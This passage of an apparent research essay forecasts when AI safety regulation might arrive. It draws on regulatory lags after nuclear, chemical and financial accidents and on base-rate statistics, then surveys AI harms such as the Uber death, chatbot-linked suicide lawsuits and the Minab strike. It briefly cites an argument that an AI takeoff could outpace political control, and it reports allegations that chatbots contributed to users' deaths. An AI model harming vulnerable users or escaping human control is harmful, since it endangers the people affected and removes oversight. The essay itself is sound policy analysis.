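The later steps are harder for treaties, because many governments have to complete them together. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Fukushima all alarmed governments around the world, but only Chernobyl and the ozone hole led to binding treaties within a few years. Five conditions help explain the difference.

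| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable international institution already exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| The main governments want an agreement | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A solution is available | Not for a treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
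| **Result** | No treaty | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Two conventions in five months | Non-binding plan |

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The accident exposed the lack of a general treaty requiring countries to warn their neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both sides in the Cold War belonged, had already worked on the problem. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* lists the agency's 1984 guidelines on emergency assistance and its 1985 guidelines on reporting releases of radiation that cross borders.

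On May 21 the agency's board called for two conventions that would take these guidelines into account. Experts from 62 countries began drafting on July 21 and agreed on both texts by August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted them on September 26, five months after the explosion.

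The conventions came quickly partly because they required so little. One requires countries to report an accident's time, location and nature, and the other helps them assist each other afterwards, but neither requires anyone to make a reactor safer. The notification convention needed the consent of only three countries to enter into force, and any country could opt out of its binding procedures for settling disputes. According to the IAEA record, one delegate at the conference that adopted the two conventions observed that they did not address preparedness. A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties. Similarly, after Bhopal, the United States passed a disclosure law in 22 months but took seven years to issue a rule on running plants safely.

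The ozone hole fits the five conditions less neatly. Governments had signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the hole, so the UN Environment Programme already provided a forum for negotiations. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes and came to support international limits in 1986. But when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were causing the hole. A well-supported theory from 1974 was enough for governments to agree to a partial cut, which they later tightened.

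Three Mile Island released very little radiation and harmed nobody abroad. It exposed failings in American training and emergency planning, which the United States could correct without a treaty. Nuclear companies set up their own inspection body in December 1979. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with a binding national rule that made adequate emergency plans a condition of a reactor's licence.

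In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima and forced more than 160,000 people to leave nearby towns. The IAEA's 151 member states endorsed an action plan on September 22 (IAEA, 2011). The plan was voluntary, and Eco-Business' *UN atom agency sees “significant” nuclear safety progress* reports that some countries criticised it for lacking mandatory steps.

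In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to design plants to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. The text, which the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces, added that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants," which could have meant expensive changes for countries with many old reactors. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, as the Bloomberg headline *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* indicates. Opponents argued that ratification would stall in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times (2015). The parties had also agreed to proceed by consensus, which let a few countries block a text that most might have accepted. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted a non-binding declaration that calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements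 to existing plants.

Japan itself did much more. It set up a new nuclear regulator in September 2012, and the regulator's binding standards for both old and new reactors took effect in July 2013, 28 months after the accident.

Four cases are too few to establish five conditions. A suitable institution existed in all four, yet the outcomes differed, so having one cannot be sufficient. Cross-border harm and political alignment match the outcomes exactly, but political alignment nearly restates the outcome, since governments that want an agreement usually reach one. How much a proposal demands of governments may explain as much as any of the five conditions. The Chernobyl conventions required governments to contact each other about accidents, whereas the Swiss amendment could have required them to rebuild power stations.

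Covid-19 is not in the table, but it is a useful check. It spread worldwide, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed to organise a response. Governments still took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025. The agreement gives the WHO no direct enforcement power, and the United States did not join it. The origin of the virus was disputed, and rivalry between the United States and China made that dispute harder to settle.

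National law is more likely to follow an accident than the treaty record suggests. A country can regulate its own companies without its rivals' agreement, even after an accident that harmed nobody abroad. The United States did so after Three Mile Island and Japan after Fukushima, though both already had nuclear safety laws to build on.

### Five weeks: the flash crash

A regulator that already has the necessary power can act much faster than a legislature. The stock-market crash of May 6, 2010 wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes before prices largely recovered, according to Bloomberg's *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010). After the crash of 1987, exchanges had adopted "circuit breakers", which halt all trading after a steep fall. But the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the 2010 crash narrowly missed, according to an analysis quoted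 in the *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*. Trading therefore continued while some shares sold at absurd prices, including a few at one cent.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already had the power to approve exchanges' rules, so it did not need a new law. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, called in the heads of the exchanges. They proposed the five-minute trading pauses, at first only for shares in the S&P 500 index, and the SEC published the proposal for comment. According to the SEC (2010), it approved the rules in June and expected exchanges to start applying them a day later. All six steps took five weeks.

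The SEC acted before anyone had fully explained the crash. Government staff released preliminary findings on May 18 and full ones on September 30, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records. The full report emphasised a single automated sale of futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. In 2015 prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. A pause in trading can help regardless of what starts a fall, so regulators could act once they knew how the damage happened and leave the original cause until later.

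They also made the rule easy to change. The pauses began as a trial due to end on December 10. In September the SEC extended them to the shares in the Russell 1000 index and to some funds. On May 31, 2012, it approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012).

Few other accidents occur in such favourable conditions. The exchanges proposed the rule, it cost them little, and the idea of a trading halt was over twenty years old. Proposals to restrict high-frequency trading itself, which would have cost trading firms a lot, made no such progress.

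### From the vote to the rule

Legislatures seldom reject a safety bill in the final vote. The House passed both the drug amendments of 1962 and the car safety bill of 1966 unanimously. Bills more often fail earlier, in committee or because the other chamber never takes them up. A lopsided vote in one chamber therefore doesn't prove that a law is coming. The House passed the Roberts bill on government cars twice before the Senate agreed to it.

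A law can also take years to have an effect, especially if it leaves the details to an agency. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, respond to public comments, weigh costs and benefits, and defend the result in court. Wansley's 2016 law review article, *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that these requirements work particularly badly for new technologies. The agency often waits because it lacks the facts to answer sceptical comments and companies can slow it down by submitting comments in bulk. Meanwhile the industry gains customers and allies, and by the time the agency can justify a rule, the industry may be strong enough to stop it.

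Wansley's window, unlike one opened by an accident, is open from the start, while the industry is small, and closes as the industry grows. If Wansley and Kingdon are both right, a technology has one early period when regulation is fairly easy, and after that regulators depend largely on accidents and elections. Nuclear power got its licensing law in that early period, while software companies grew past theirs without one. Wansley concedes that the argument cannot be proved in the abstract and relies mainly on two examples, fracking and e-cigarettes. Aviation is an exception, because its companies asked for a strict law as they were growing.

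### Rules aimed at the last accident

Many people distrust laws that follow accidents, because legislators in a hurry may regulate the last accident instead of the danger that remains. The passenger ship *Eastland* is an example. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, reformers campaigned for lifeboats for everyone, and in 1915 Congress passed a law that required many ships to carry more. The *Eastland* was already unstable, and its owners added boats and rafts high on the ship. On July 24, 1915, it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The extra weight made the ship less stable, though it was probably not the only cause.

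The price-band system that replaced the trading halts of 2010 also had side effects. On August 24, 2015, it triggered nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. With so many securities stopping and starting, traders found it harder to work out what the funds were worth. Wansley raises a different worry, that a single well-publicised collision involving a self-driving car could turn the public against a technology that might prevent many others.

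Defenders of post-accident laws reply that most of the content is older than the accident. The steamboat act of 1852 is one example, and the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions also had earlier work to start from. On this view, specialists work out what a law will contain beforehand, and an accident determines when it passes.

That answers the charge of haste well, but it only partly answers the charge of misdirection. A proposal written before an accident may have little to do with it, as the efficacy requirement of 1962 had little to do with thalidomide. Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect this, since specialists with a proposal look for a problem to attach it to. The result can still be good policy, as many people think the efficacy requirement was. But someone forecasting the content of the next law would learn more from the bills already in committee than from guessing what kind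 of accident will come.

### What could be ready beforehand

Legislators and experts can complete steps 3 and 4 before any accident by drafting a proposal and giving a regulator the power to adopt it. They can do part of step 2 by requiring companies to keep records and report smaller failures, and by appointing investigators in advance. They can shorten step 6 by hiring staff and writing technical standards early. Attention and votes are much harder to arrange, and the argument over whether AI needs a "warning shot" is largely about those two.

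Preparing before an accident could make a binding rule more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the six steps has an independent 80% chance of success. An accident then leads to a binding rule with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If steps 3 and 4 are already complete, the probability rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Real steps are not independent, since a shocking accident both attracts attention and makes votes easier to win. The calculation also leaves out the time that preparation may save, which can let a proposal pass before attention moves on.

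Wansley would go further and let agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a risky technology while they run experiments on how to regulate it. The moratorium would keep the industry from becoming entrenched, and once the experiments ended, the agency would have to either write a rule or lift the moratorium. Wansley acknowledges that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, where a moratorium would be hardest to end in an orderly way. For this forecast, a law giving an agency this power over AI releases would count as a level 3 standard, even if no accident had happened and the agency had never used the power.

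## Turning the dates into a base rate

Half of the thirteen technologies in the table below had a binding national safety standard within 48 years of their first sale in the United States. When an accident led to a law, the law usually came one or two years later. A standard came before the first serious harm in only two cases. All three figures depend on choices about what to count, some of which affect the results far more than others.

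### Thirteen technologies

| Technology (United States) | First sale | First death | Trigger event | First binding national standard | Lag from sale | Lag from death | Lag from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | 1999, perhaps 1989 | None | Existing drug law | Below 0 | Below 0 | – |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1961 | None | 1954 | −3 years | −7 years | – |
| Vaccines and serums | About 1892 | 1901 | St. Louis deaths, 1901 | 1902 | 10 years | 1 year | 8 months |
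| Aircraft | 1914 | 1908 | None | 1926 | 12 years | 18 years | – |
| Steamboats | 1807 | By 1816 | *Moselle*, 1838 | 1838 | 31 years | 22 years | 2 months |
| PCBs | 1929 | Unclear | None agreed | 1976 | 47 years | – | – |
| CFCs | About 1930 | Untraceable | None agreed | 1978 | 48 years | – | – |
| Software security | 1969 | None clear | – | None yet | Over 57 years | – | – |
| Cars | 1896 | 1899 | General Motors scandal, 1966 | 1966 | 70 years | 67 years | 6 months |
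| PFAS | Late 1940s | Untraceable | None agreed | 2024 | About 75 years | – | – |
| Asbestos | 1870s | About 1900 | None agreed | 1971 | About 95 years | About 70 years | – |
| Chemical plants | 19th century | Unknown | Bhopal, 1984 | 1986 | About a century | – | 22 months |
| Medicines | Before 1800 | Unknown | None clear | 1906 | Over a century | – | – |

The table counts standards of any level, including laws that only require honest labels or disclosure. Each technology gets one row, so Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide come under medicines, which Congress first regulated in 1906. The table leaves out high-frequency trading because its harms are financial.

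The median of the thirteen lags is 48 years, the lag for CFCs. Software has no standard yet, but its lag already exceeds 48 years, so its final length won't change the median. The vague dates for asbestos, chemical plants and medicines don't matter much either, since those lags would be well above the median on any reasonable reading.

The median wait is much shorter, 18 years, when counted from the first death, but only seven rows have a usable date for that. These are mostly technologies that kill suddenly, so the wait is shorter partly because chemicals that do harm slowly are left out.

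### From the trigger to the law

After five well-known disasters, the wait for a law was 8 months for Elixir Sulfanilamide, 11 for thalidomide, 22 for Bhopal, 26 for the Grand Canyon collision and 71 for Seveso. The median is 22 months. Adding six more triggers lowers it to 11 months. The steamboat laws followed the *Henry Clay* by about one month and the *Moselle* by about two. The car law came 6 months after the General Motors scandal. The antitoxin law took 8 months, the oil spill law 17 and the aircraft certification law 26.

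That median still covers only accidents that led to a law. The *Aetna* exploded fourteen years before the first steamboat law and the *Helen McGregor* about eight years before it. Including both raises the median from 11 months to 17. If more than half of all such accidents never led to a law, the median wait from accident to law is infinite, and 11 or 22 months is only the median wait when a law does pass.

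Counting from the trigger date also leaves out the time people took to notice the harm. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots run by general-purpose AI, proposes measuring "reporting latency" separately from "institutional response time". The reporting latency for thalidomide was about four years, so a faster Congress could have shortened only the eleven months that followed.

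### How often the standard came first

Nuclear power and recombinant DNA had a binding standard before they did any known serious harm, so the raw share is 2 out of 13, or 15%. For samples this small, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. If something happened in *k* cases out of *n*, the rule estimates the chance that it happens in the next case as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Here that is 3/15, or 20%. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. As Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, the plain ratio *k*/*n* gives a chance of zero after a few straight failures, which is far too confident.

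In the four usual examples (cars, aircraft, medicines and chemicals), harm came before the standard every time. The plain ratio therefore puts the chance of a standard coming first at zero, whereas Laplace's rule puts it at 1/6, or 17%. Using all thirteen cases hardly changes that estimate but narrows the uncertainty. Under the rule's assumptions, a 90% range for the underlying share runs from about 1% to 45% with four cases. With thirteen, it runs from about 6% to 39%, which is still wide.

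A small sample is even weaker evidence for a universal law. Zabell (1989) discusses a result associated with the philosopher C. D. Broad: if the first *m* balls drawn from an urn of *n* are all black, the probability that every ball is black is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1). If the four usual cases are drawn from fifty comparable technologies, and harm came first in all four, the probability that it came first in all fifty is 5/51, or about 10%. Four cases are far too few to support the claim that "regulation is always written in blood," and nuclear power is a counterexample.

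CFCs could count as a third success. The 1978 ban on most spray cans came seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole, although the damage had presumably begun by then. Three successes would give 4/15, or 27%.

The threshold for harm affects the base rate far more than that borderline case does. Suppose a technology passes only if its standard came before any single event that killed 100 people or cost $1 billion. Steamboats fail this test because of the *Moselle*, chemical plants because of Bhopal, and software because of NotPetya. The other ten pass, so Laplace's rule gives 11/15, or 73%.

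In the same history, binding rules came before the first serious harm in 20% of cases and before any large single event in 73%. The 73% is partly an artefact. PCBs, CFCs, asbestos and PFAS pass only because they do harm too gradually to produce a single event, and without them the figure is 7/11, or 64%. Medicines pass partly because records from before 1906 are poor. But cars, aircraft and vaccines pass because they killed people in small numbers for years and Congress acted before any one accident killed a hundred.

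### A yearly rate

A median lag can be converted into a hazard rate. If a standard has the same chance *λ* of arriving in every year, the share of technologies still without one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). At the median that share is one half, which gives

*λ* = 0.693 / median lag,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A median of 48 years means a rate of 1.4% a year. At that rate, a technology that has just gone on sale has a 7% chance of a standard within five years and a 13% chance within ten.

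Counting years of exposure gives nearly the same answer. The eleven technologies that went on sale without a standard spent a combined total of about 650 years without one, and ten of them eventually got one. Ten divided by 650 is about 1.5% a year. Software still has no standard, so it correctly adds 57 years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

But the rate was not constant. In their first twelve years on sale, the eleven technologies gained two standards in 130 years of combined exposure, or 1.5% a year. From year 12 to year 46, they gained one standard in about 290 combined years, or 0.3% a year. After that the rate rose again. These rates are rough because there were so few events, but the early standards and the long gap roughly fit Wansley's theory of an early window.

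The later rise probably has more to do with American politics than with the age of each technology. Cornell, Noll and Weingast (1976) observed in *Safety Regulation* that Congress had passed several laws since the late 1960s that expanded the federal role in product and workplace safety. Four of the ten standards that came after a technology's first sale were adopted between 1966 and 1978 (cars, asbestos, PCBs and CFCs), so they are hardly independent cases. The median lag of 48 years would be 31 if that wave of regulation had come twenty years earlier, and about 67 if it had come twenty years later. It therefore depends largely on how long before the 1970s American companies began selling PCBs and CFCs.

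Laplace's rule needs a change before it can handle waiting times. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. The evidence is identical, so the difference comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of unit. Sevilla and Erdil's replacement says that after *S* events in *T* years, the probability of no event in the next *t* years is

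(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−(*S* + 1)).

For software security in the United States, *S* is 0 and *T* is 57. The probability of no general standard in the next ten years is 1/(1 + 10/57), or 85%, which leaves a 15% chance of one. The constant-rate method gave 13%, so the two methods agree well for an old technology.

The formula and the historical record disagree badly for a new technology. After one year on sale without a standard, the formula gives a 50% chance of getting one in the following year, but none of the eleven technologies got a standard in its first nine years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. For a young technology, the record of other technologies is a better guide than its own brief history.

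### How much the choices matter

Each row below changes one thing about the table of thirteen technologies and recalculates the median.

| Choice | Median lag | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All thirteen technologies, as listed | 48 years | 1.4% |
| Date aircraft from 1903 instead of 1914 | 48 years | 1.4% |
| Date aircraft, steamboats and nuclear power from the first working machine | About 50 years | 1.4% |
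| Count state laws on driving as car standards | 47 years | 1.5% |
| Count only approval laws and bans | 48 years | 1.4% |
| Count only approval laws, and leave out PCBs and CFCs | Over 57 years | Under 1.2% |
| Use the earliest known date in any country | 47 years | 1.5% |
| Leave out software | 47.5 years | 1.5% |
| Leave out nuclear power and recombinant DNA | 57 to 70 years | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| Leave out PCBs, CFCs, asbestos and PFAS | 31 years | 2.2% |
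| Leave out those four and chemical plants | 21.5 years | 3.2% |

Changing an individual date mostly has little effect on the median. Dating aviation from the Wrights' first flight in 1903 lengthens its lag from 12 years to 23 but doesn't change the median, because 23 is still in the lower half. Redating steamboats makes slightly more difference. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that John Fitch was demonstrating a steamboat in the 1780s, though he could not carry passengers or freight more cheaply than a horse. Starting there would lengthen the steamboat lag from 31 years to about 50. Dates matter more in a smaller sample. With the five chemical rows removed, dating aviation from 1903 raises the median from 21.5 years to 27.

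Requiring a stricter kind of law changes the median less than one might expect, but this is misleading because fewer technologies ever meet the stricter standard. If labeling laws don't count and medicines have to wait for the safety tests of 1938, their lag grows by 32 years, but the median stays the same because their lag was already among the longest. Cars, chemical plants, PFAS and software still have no general requirement of approval before sale, and for cars the wait has lasted 130 years so far. A forecast about licensing should therefore give less weight to the median and more to the fact that four of the thirteen technologies have never had such a requirement.

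A looser definition can turn a late case into an early one. Britain's red flag law of 1865 preceded the petrol car. According to AEI, an American think tank, Vermont passed a similar law in 1894, two years before the Duryeas sold their cars. Counting either law as the first car standard changes the lag from 70 years to less than zero, raises the share of cases where standards came first to 3 out of 13, and moves the median by one year.

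Existing law creates a similar difficulty. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a new technology typically needs no new substantive law, only clarification of how existing law applies to it, since robbing someone is equally illegal with a sword or a 3D-printed gun. A count of only the first *new* standards would have missed the old drug law that covered recombinant insulin, and would have recorded genetic engineering as unregulated. But a law against robbery doesn't require the gun's maker to do anything. A forecast about safety standards should therefore count old law only where it puts a duty on the developer or seller, as drug law did.

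### Which technologies belong in the table

The largest changes come from adding or removing whole technologies. Leaving out the two standards-first cases moves the median to between 57 and 70 years. The exact figure is unknown because the middle case is then software, whose wait has not ended.

Whether to leave out nuclear power and recombinant DNA depends on the question. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, an introduction to forecasting, uses the example of whether President Biden would complete his term. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five terms that ended sooner raises the base rate to 49 of 53, or 92%. Similarly, all thirteen cases are relevant to a product that is not yet on sale, but once it is on sale without a standard, those two cases no longer apply and the longer median is the right one.

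Removing the slow-acting chemicals instead lowers the median to 31 years. A decent argument for removing them is that the delay in regulating a technology like asbestos should not be used to predict the delay for one whose failures are sudden and visible. But this requires knowing in advance what kind of harm a technology will do, and it would be easy to keep removing awkward cases until the median matched what one already believed.

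Selection also affects the evidence that oversight follows incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, says that many industries introduced rigorous third-party oversight "only after serious incidents compelled action". Its examples are medicines and aviation, which have the same selection bias as the usual four, and even in aviation the Air Commerce Act doesn't fit that pattern.

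The table also leaves out the many inventions that people feared but that turned out to be harmless and needed no standard. A 2013 European Environment Agency review suggests that this group is small. It examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and environmental hazards and confirmed only four. The agency favours early precaution and chose how to define a false alarm, so the true number may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

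Young technologies without a standard are probably missing too, and adding them incorrectly would make the median lag too short. In an invented example, three more technologies have each been on sale for 20 years with no standard. Treating 20 years as their final lag would lower the median from 48 years to 39. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method. At each lag where a standard arrived, it looks at the technologies observed for that long without one, and reduces the estimated share still waiting by the fraction of them that got a standard at that point. The three added technologies count among those waiting until year 20 and then drop out of the calculation, so the median stays at 48 years.

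### Earlier attempts to measure the lag

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in one part of society and the adjustment it forces elsewhere. *Sources of Social Change* summarises one of his main examples. American factories became much more dangerous in the decades after the Civil War, but the old law of negligence left injured workers without adequate compensation. States began to pass lasting compensation laws only around 1911, roughly forty years after the machines arrived. That lag is close to the median of 48 years, but it is a single case and concerns compensating injuries, not preventing them.

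*Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, later posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the most direct attempt to apply such lags to AI. The notes complain that almost all research on the subject models delays inside heavily regulated industries, such as how long insurers take to change their prices, and that few people have compiled the time from an innovation to its regulation. They offer three estimates:

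- **High-frequency trading: more than 5 years.** The practice was marginal until 2005.
- **Self-driving cars: more than 6 years.** Several vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US military in 2005, and Nevada passed the first state law in 2011.
- **Hacking: about 30 years.** Enthusiasts learned to cheat the telephone system in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed computer crime laws in the mid-1980s.

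The notes conclude from these that political responses take time "on the order of political cycles". An AI "takeoff", a period in which AI systems rapidly become far more capable than people, could therefore last half a decade or more "without any meaningful political control". The notes add that even a takeoff of that length would be fast for political purposes.

The individual estimates are shaky. The dates given for hacking imply a lag of about 20 years before the laws, or 25 before serious enforcement began in 1990, rather than 30. Google urged Nevada to pass its law on self-driving cars, which was meant to let companies test them, so it hardly counts as a government responding to a danger. Two of the three figures are minimums because those cases were still open in 2013.

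The conclusion nevertheless has more support than the notes gave it. All eleven technologies in the table that went on sale without a standard stayed without one for at least ten years, twice as long as the notes assumed. A commenter on the notes added aviation, counting 17 years from the Wrights' first flight to Britain's rules of 1920. The argument is weakest where it infers "no control" from "no law". All these lags measure only how long it took to create new powers, and a government can also use powers it already has, as the SEC did within weeks of the flash crash.

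The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, measures delay from the first credible scientific warning. In many of its case studies, effective action came years or decades after the problem was identified, and in some it took more than a century. The agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and about CFCs to 1974. The first American standards came 73 years after the warning for asbestos and only four years after it for CFCs, although the lags from first sale were 95 and 48 years. For leaded petrol, the agency's *Lessons from health hazards* dates the early public warnings to 1922 to 1925 and the phase-down to 1977 to 1995, a gap of at least 52 years. The agency chose its cases to illustrate late action, so they are better evidence of how long delay can last than of how long it usually lasts.

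A less selective dataset covers fewer hazards but many countries. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2019) uses hand-collected data on when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they made drivers wear seatbelts. A country that acted early on one of these was not reliably early on another, and richer countries often did not act sooner than poorer ones.

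Coad and colleagues found no consistently quick countries, so one can't estimate the wait in each country by simply adjusting the American median up or down. This inconsistency also means that, with enough countries, one of them is likely to be early on any given hazard, more or less by chance. A forecast of when *any* country will adopt a standard should therefore give a shorter wait than a forecast for a particular country. The table of choices above understates this effect because it uses only the known foreign dates for a few technologies.

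### Have the lags become shorter?

The lags appear to have shortened. The six technologies first sold before 1900 have a median lag of about 82 years, and the seven first sold since then have a median of 47. But the older rows include whole industries, such as medicines and chemical plants, while the newer ones include single families of chemicals, and a broad category nearly always has an earlier first sale. A technology first sold in 1969 also couldn't have shown a lag of 80 years by now, even if its lag will eventually be that long.

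Legislatures seem to have become slower to respond to accidents. The four laws that followed triggers before 1950 took 1, 2, 8 and 8 months, a median of 5. The seven after 1950 took a median of 22 months. This sample too is tiny, Seveso involved ten governments, and several of the early laws already existed in draft when the accident happened. Still, these cases don't suggest that modern legislatures react faster than Congress did in 1852.

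The European Environment Agency reached a similar judgement in 2013, describing a world "faster in terms of technology adoption but slower in terms of policy action". One reason it gave is that the product has often changed by the time scientists confirm a harm, and people assume the new version is safe. Another is that companies want to recover large investments before they accept serious restrictions.

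Faster product cycles make the first of these problems worse even if lags stay the same. Figures collected by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, show that the time to bring a high-tech product to market fell from 18 months in 1993 to 10 months in 1998. A law that takes 22 months, like the one after Bhopal, would have arrived about one product generation late at the 1993 pace and two at the 1998 pace.

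## AI harms so far and forecasts of a major incident

AI passed the "any death" threshold years ago, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Whether it has passed the two higher thresholds depends mainly on one event, a US missile strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people. An AI program helped choose targets in that campaign, and people still disagree about how much it was to blame. Apart from that strike, no known event that most people would call an AI incident has killed 50 people or cost $1 billion.

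### Individual deaths

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, and the safety driver was not watching the road. As with road deaths before 1966, the criminal blame fell on the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber and later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

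Drivers had already died while using Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, so the first death came two years earlier if driver assistance counts as AI. Neither system was frontier AI. If frontier systems have caused any deaths, the most likely cases are suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

Two of these cases are especially well known. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities. His mother sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), such suits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental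 health problems.

To win, a family generally has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the death. Causation is harder to prove because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not liable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims over Setzer's death proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, leaving causation undecided. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. As of early 2026, no court had ruled that a chatbot caused a death, but California and New York had passed laws on companion chatbots.

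The evidence in these cases is unusually good in that companies keep logs, so a court can read the whole conversation. The family of an asbestos worker could rarely prove which employer's dust had done the damage. But a log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and people who are already in distress may be more likely to confide in one. A United Nations scientific panel cited severe mental health incidents involving chatbots, "including documented deaths", according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. So many people use these systems that at least one person has probably died who would have lived without a chatbot, even if nobody has proved it in a particular case.

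### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Lawfare put the toll at 175 or more. If the strike counts as an AI incident, either figure passes the two higher thresholds of 50 and 100 deaths.

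The United States chose many of its targets in the campaign with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the school site.

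In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a different account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The most detailed version came out in September in American press reports, summarised in a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. The site had once been a military facility, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.

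More than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither accepted blame nor released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Humans can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American planners using outdated maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lawfare similarly argues that the problem lies with the Defense Department, not with whether AI helped choose the target. But if the September reports are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that people might otherwise have made themselves, which would make AI a contributing cause, though probably not the main one.

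The answer therefore changes with the wording of the question:

- **AI "materially contributed" to the harm.** This is the test in California's SB 53, and the strike plausibly meets it. The law's exemption for lawful federal activity may not apply, because the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.
- **AI drove the event.** This is doubtful, since the bad data came from people and a person probably approved the strike.
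- **An AI malfunction set off the event.** This is the hardest to argue. Maven may have worked as designed on records that were wrong.

The definition of AI can matter as much as the definition of cause. If any software that takes control from a person counts as AI, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 each passed the threshold of 100 deaths. Few people classify them as AI incidents, because the software followed fixed rules. It is also unclear whether the Minab strike involved *frontier* AI. Commentators speculated that Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for defence work, was involved, but Maven is a larger system with many components.

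### The Hugging Face intrusion

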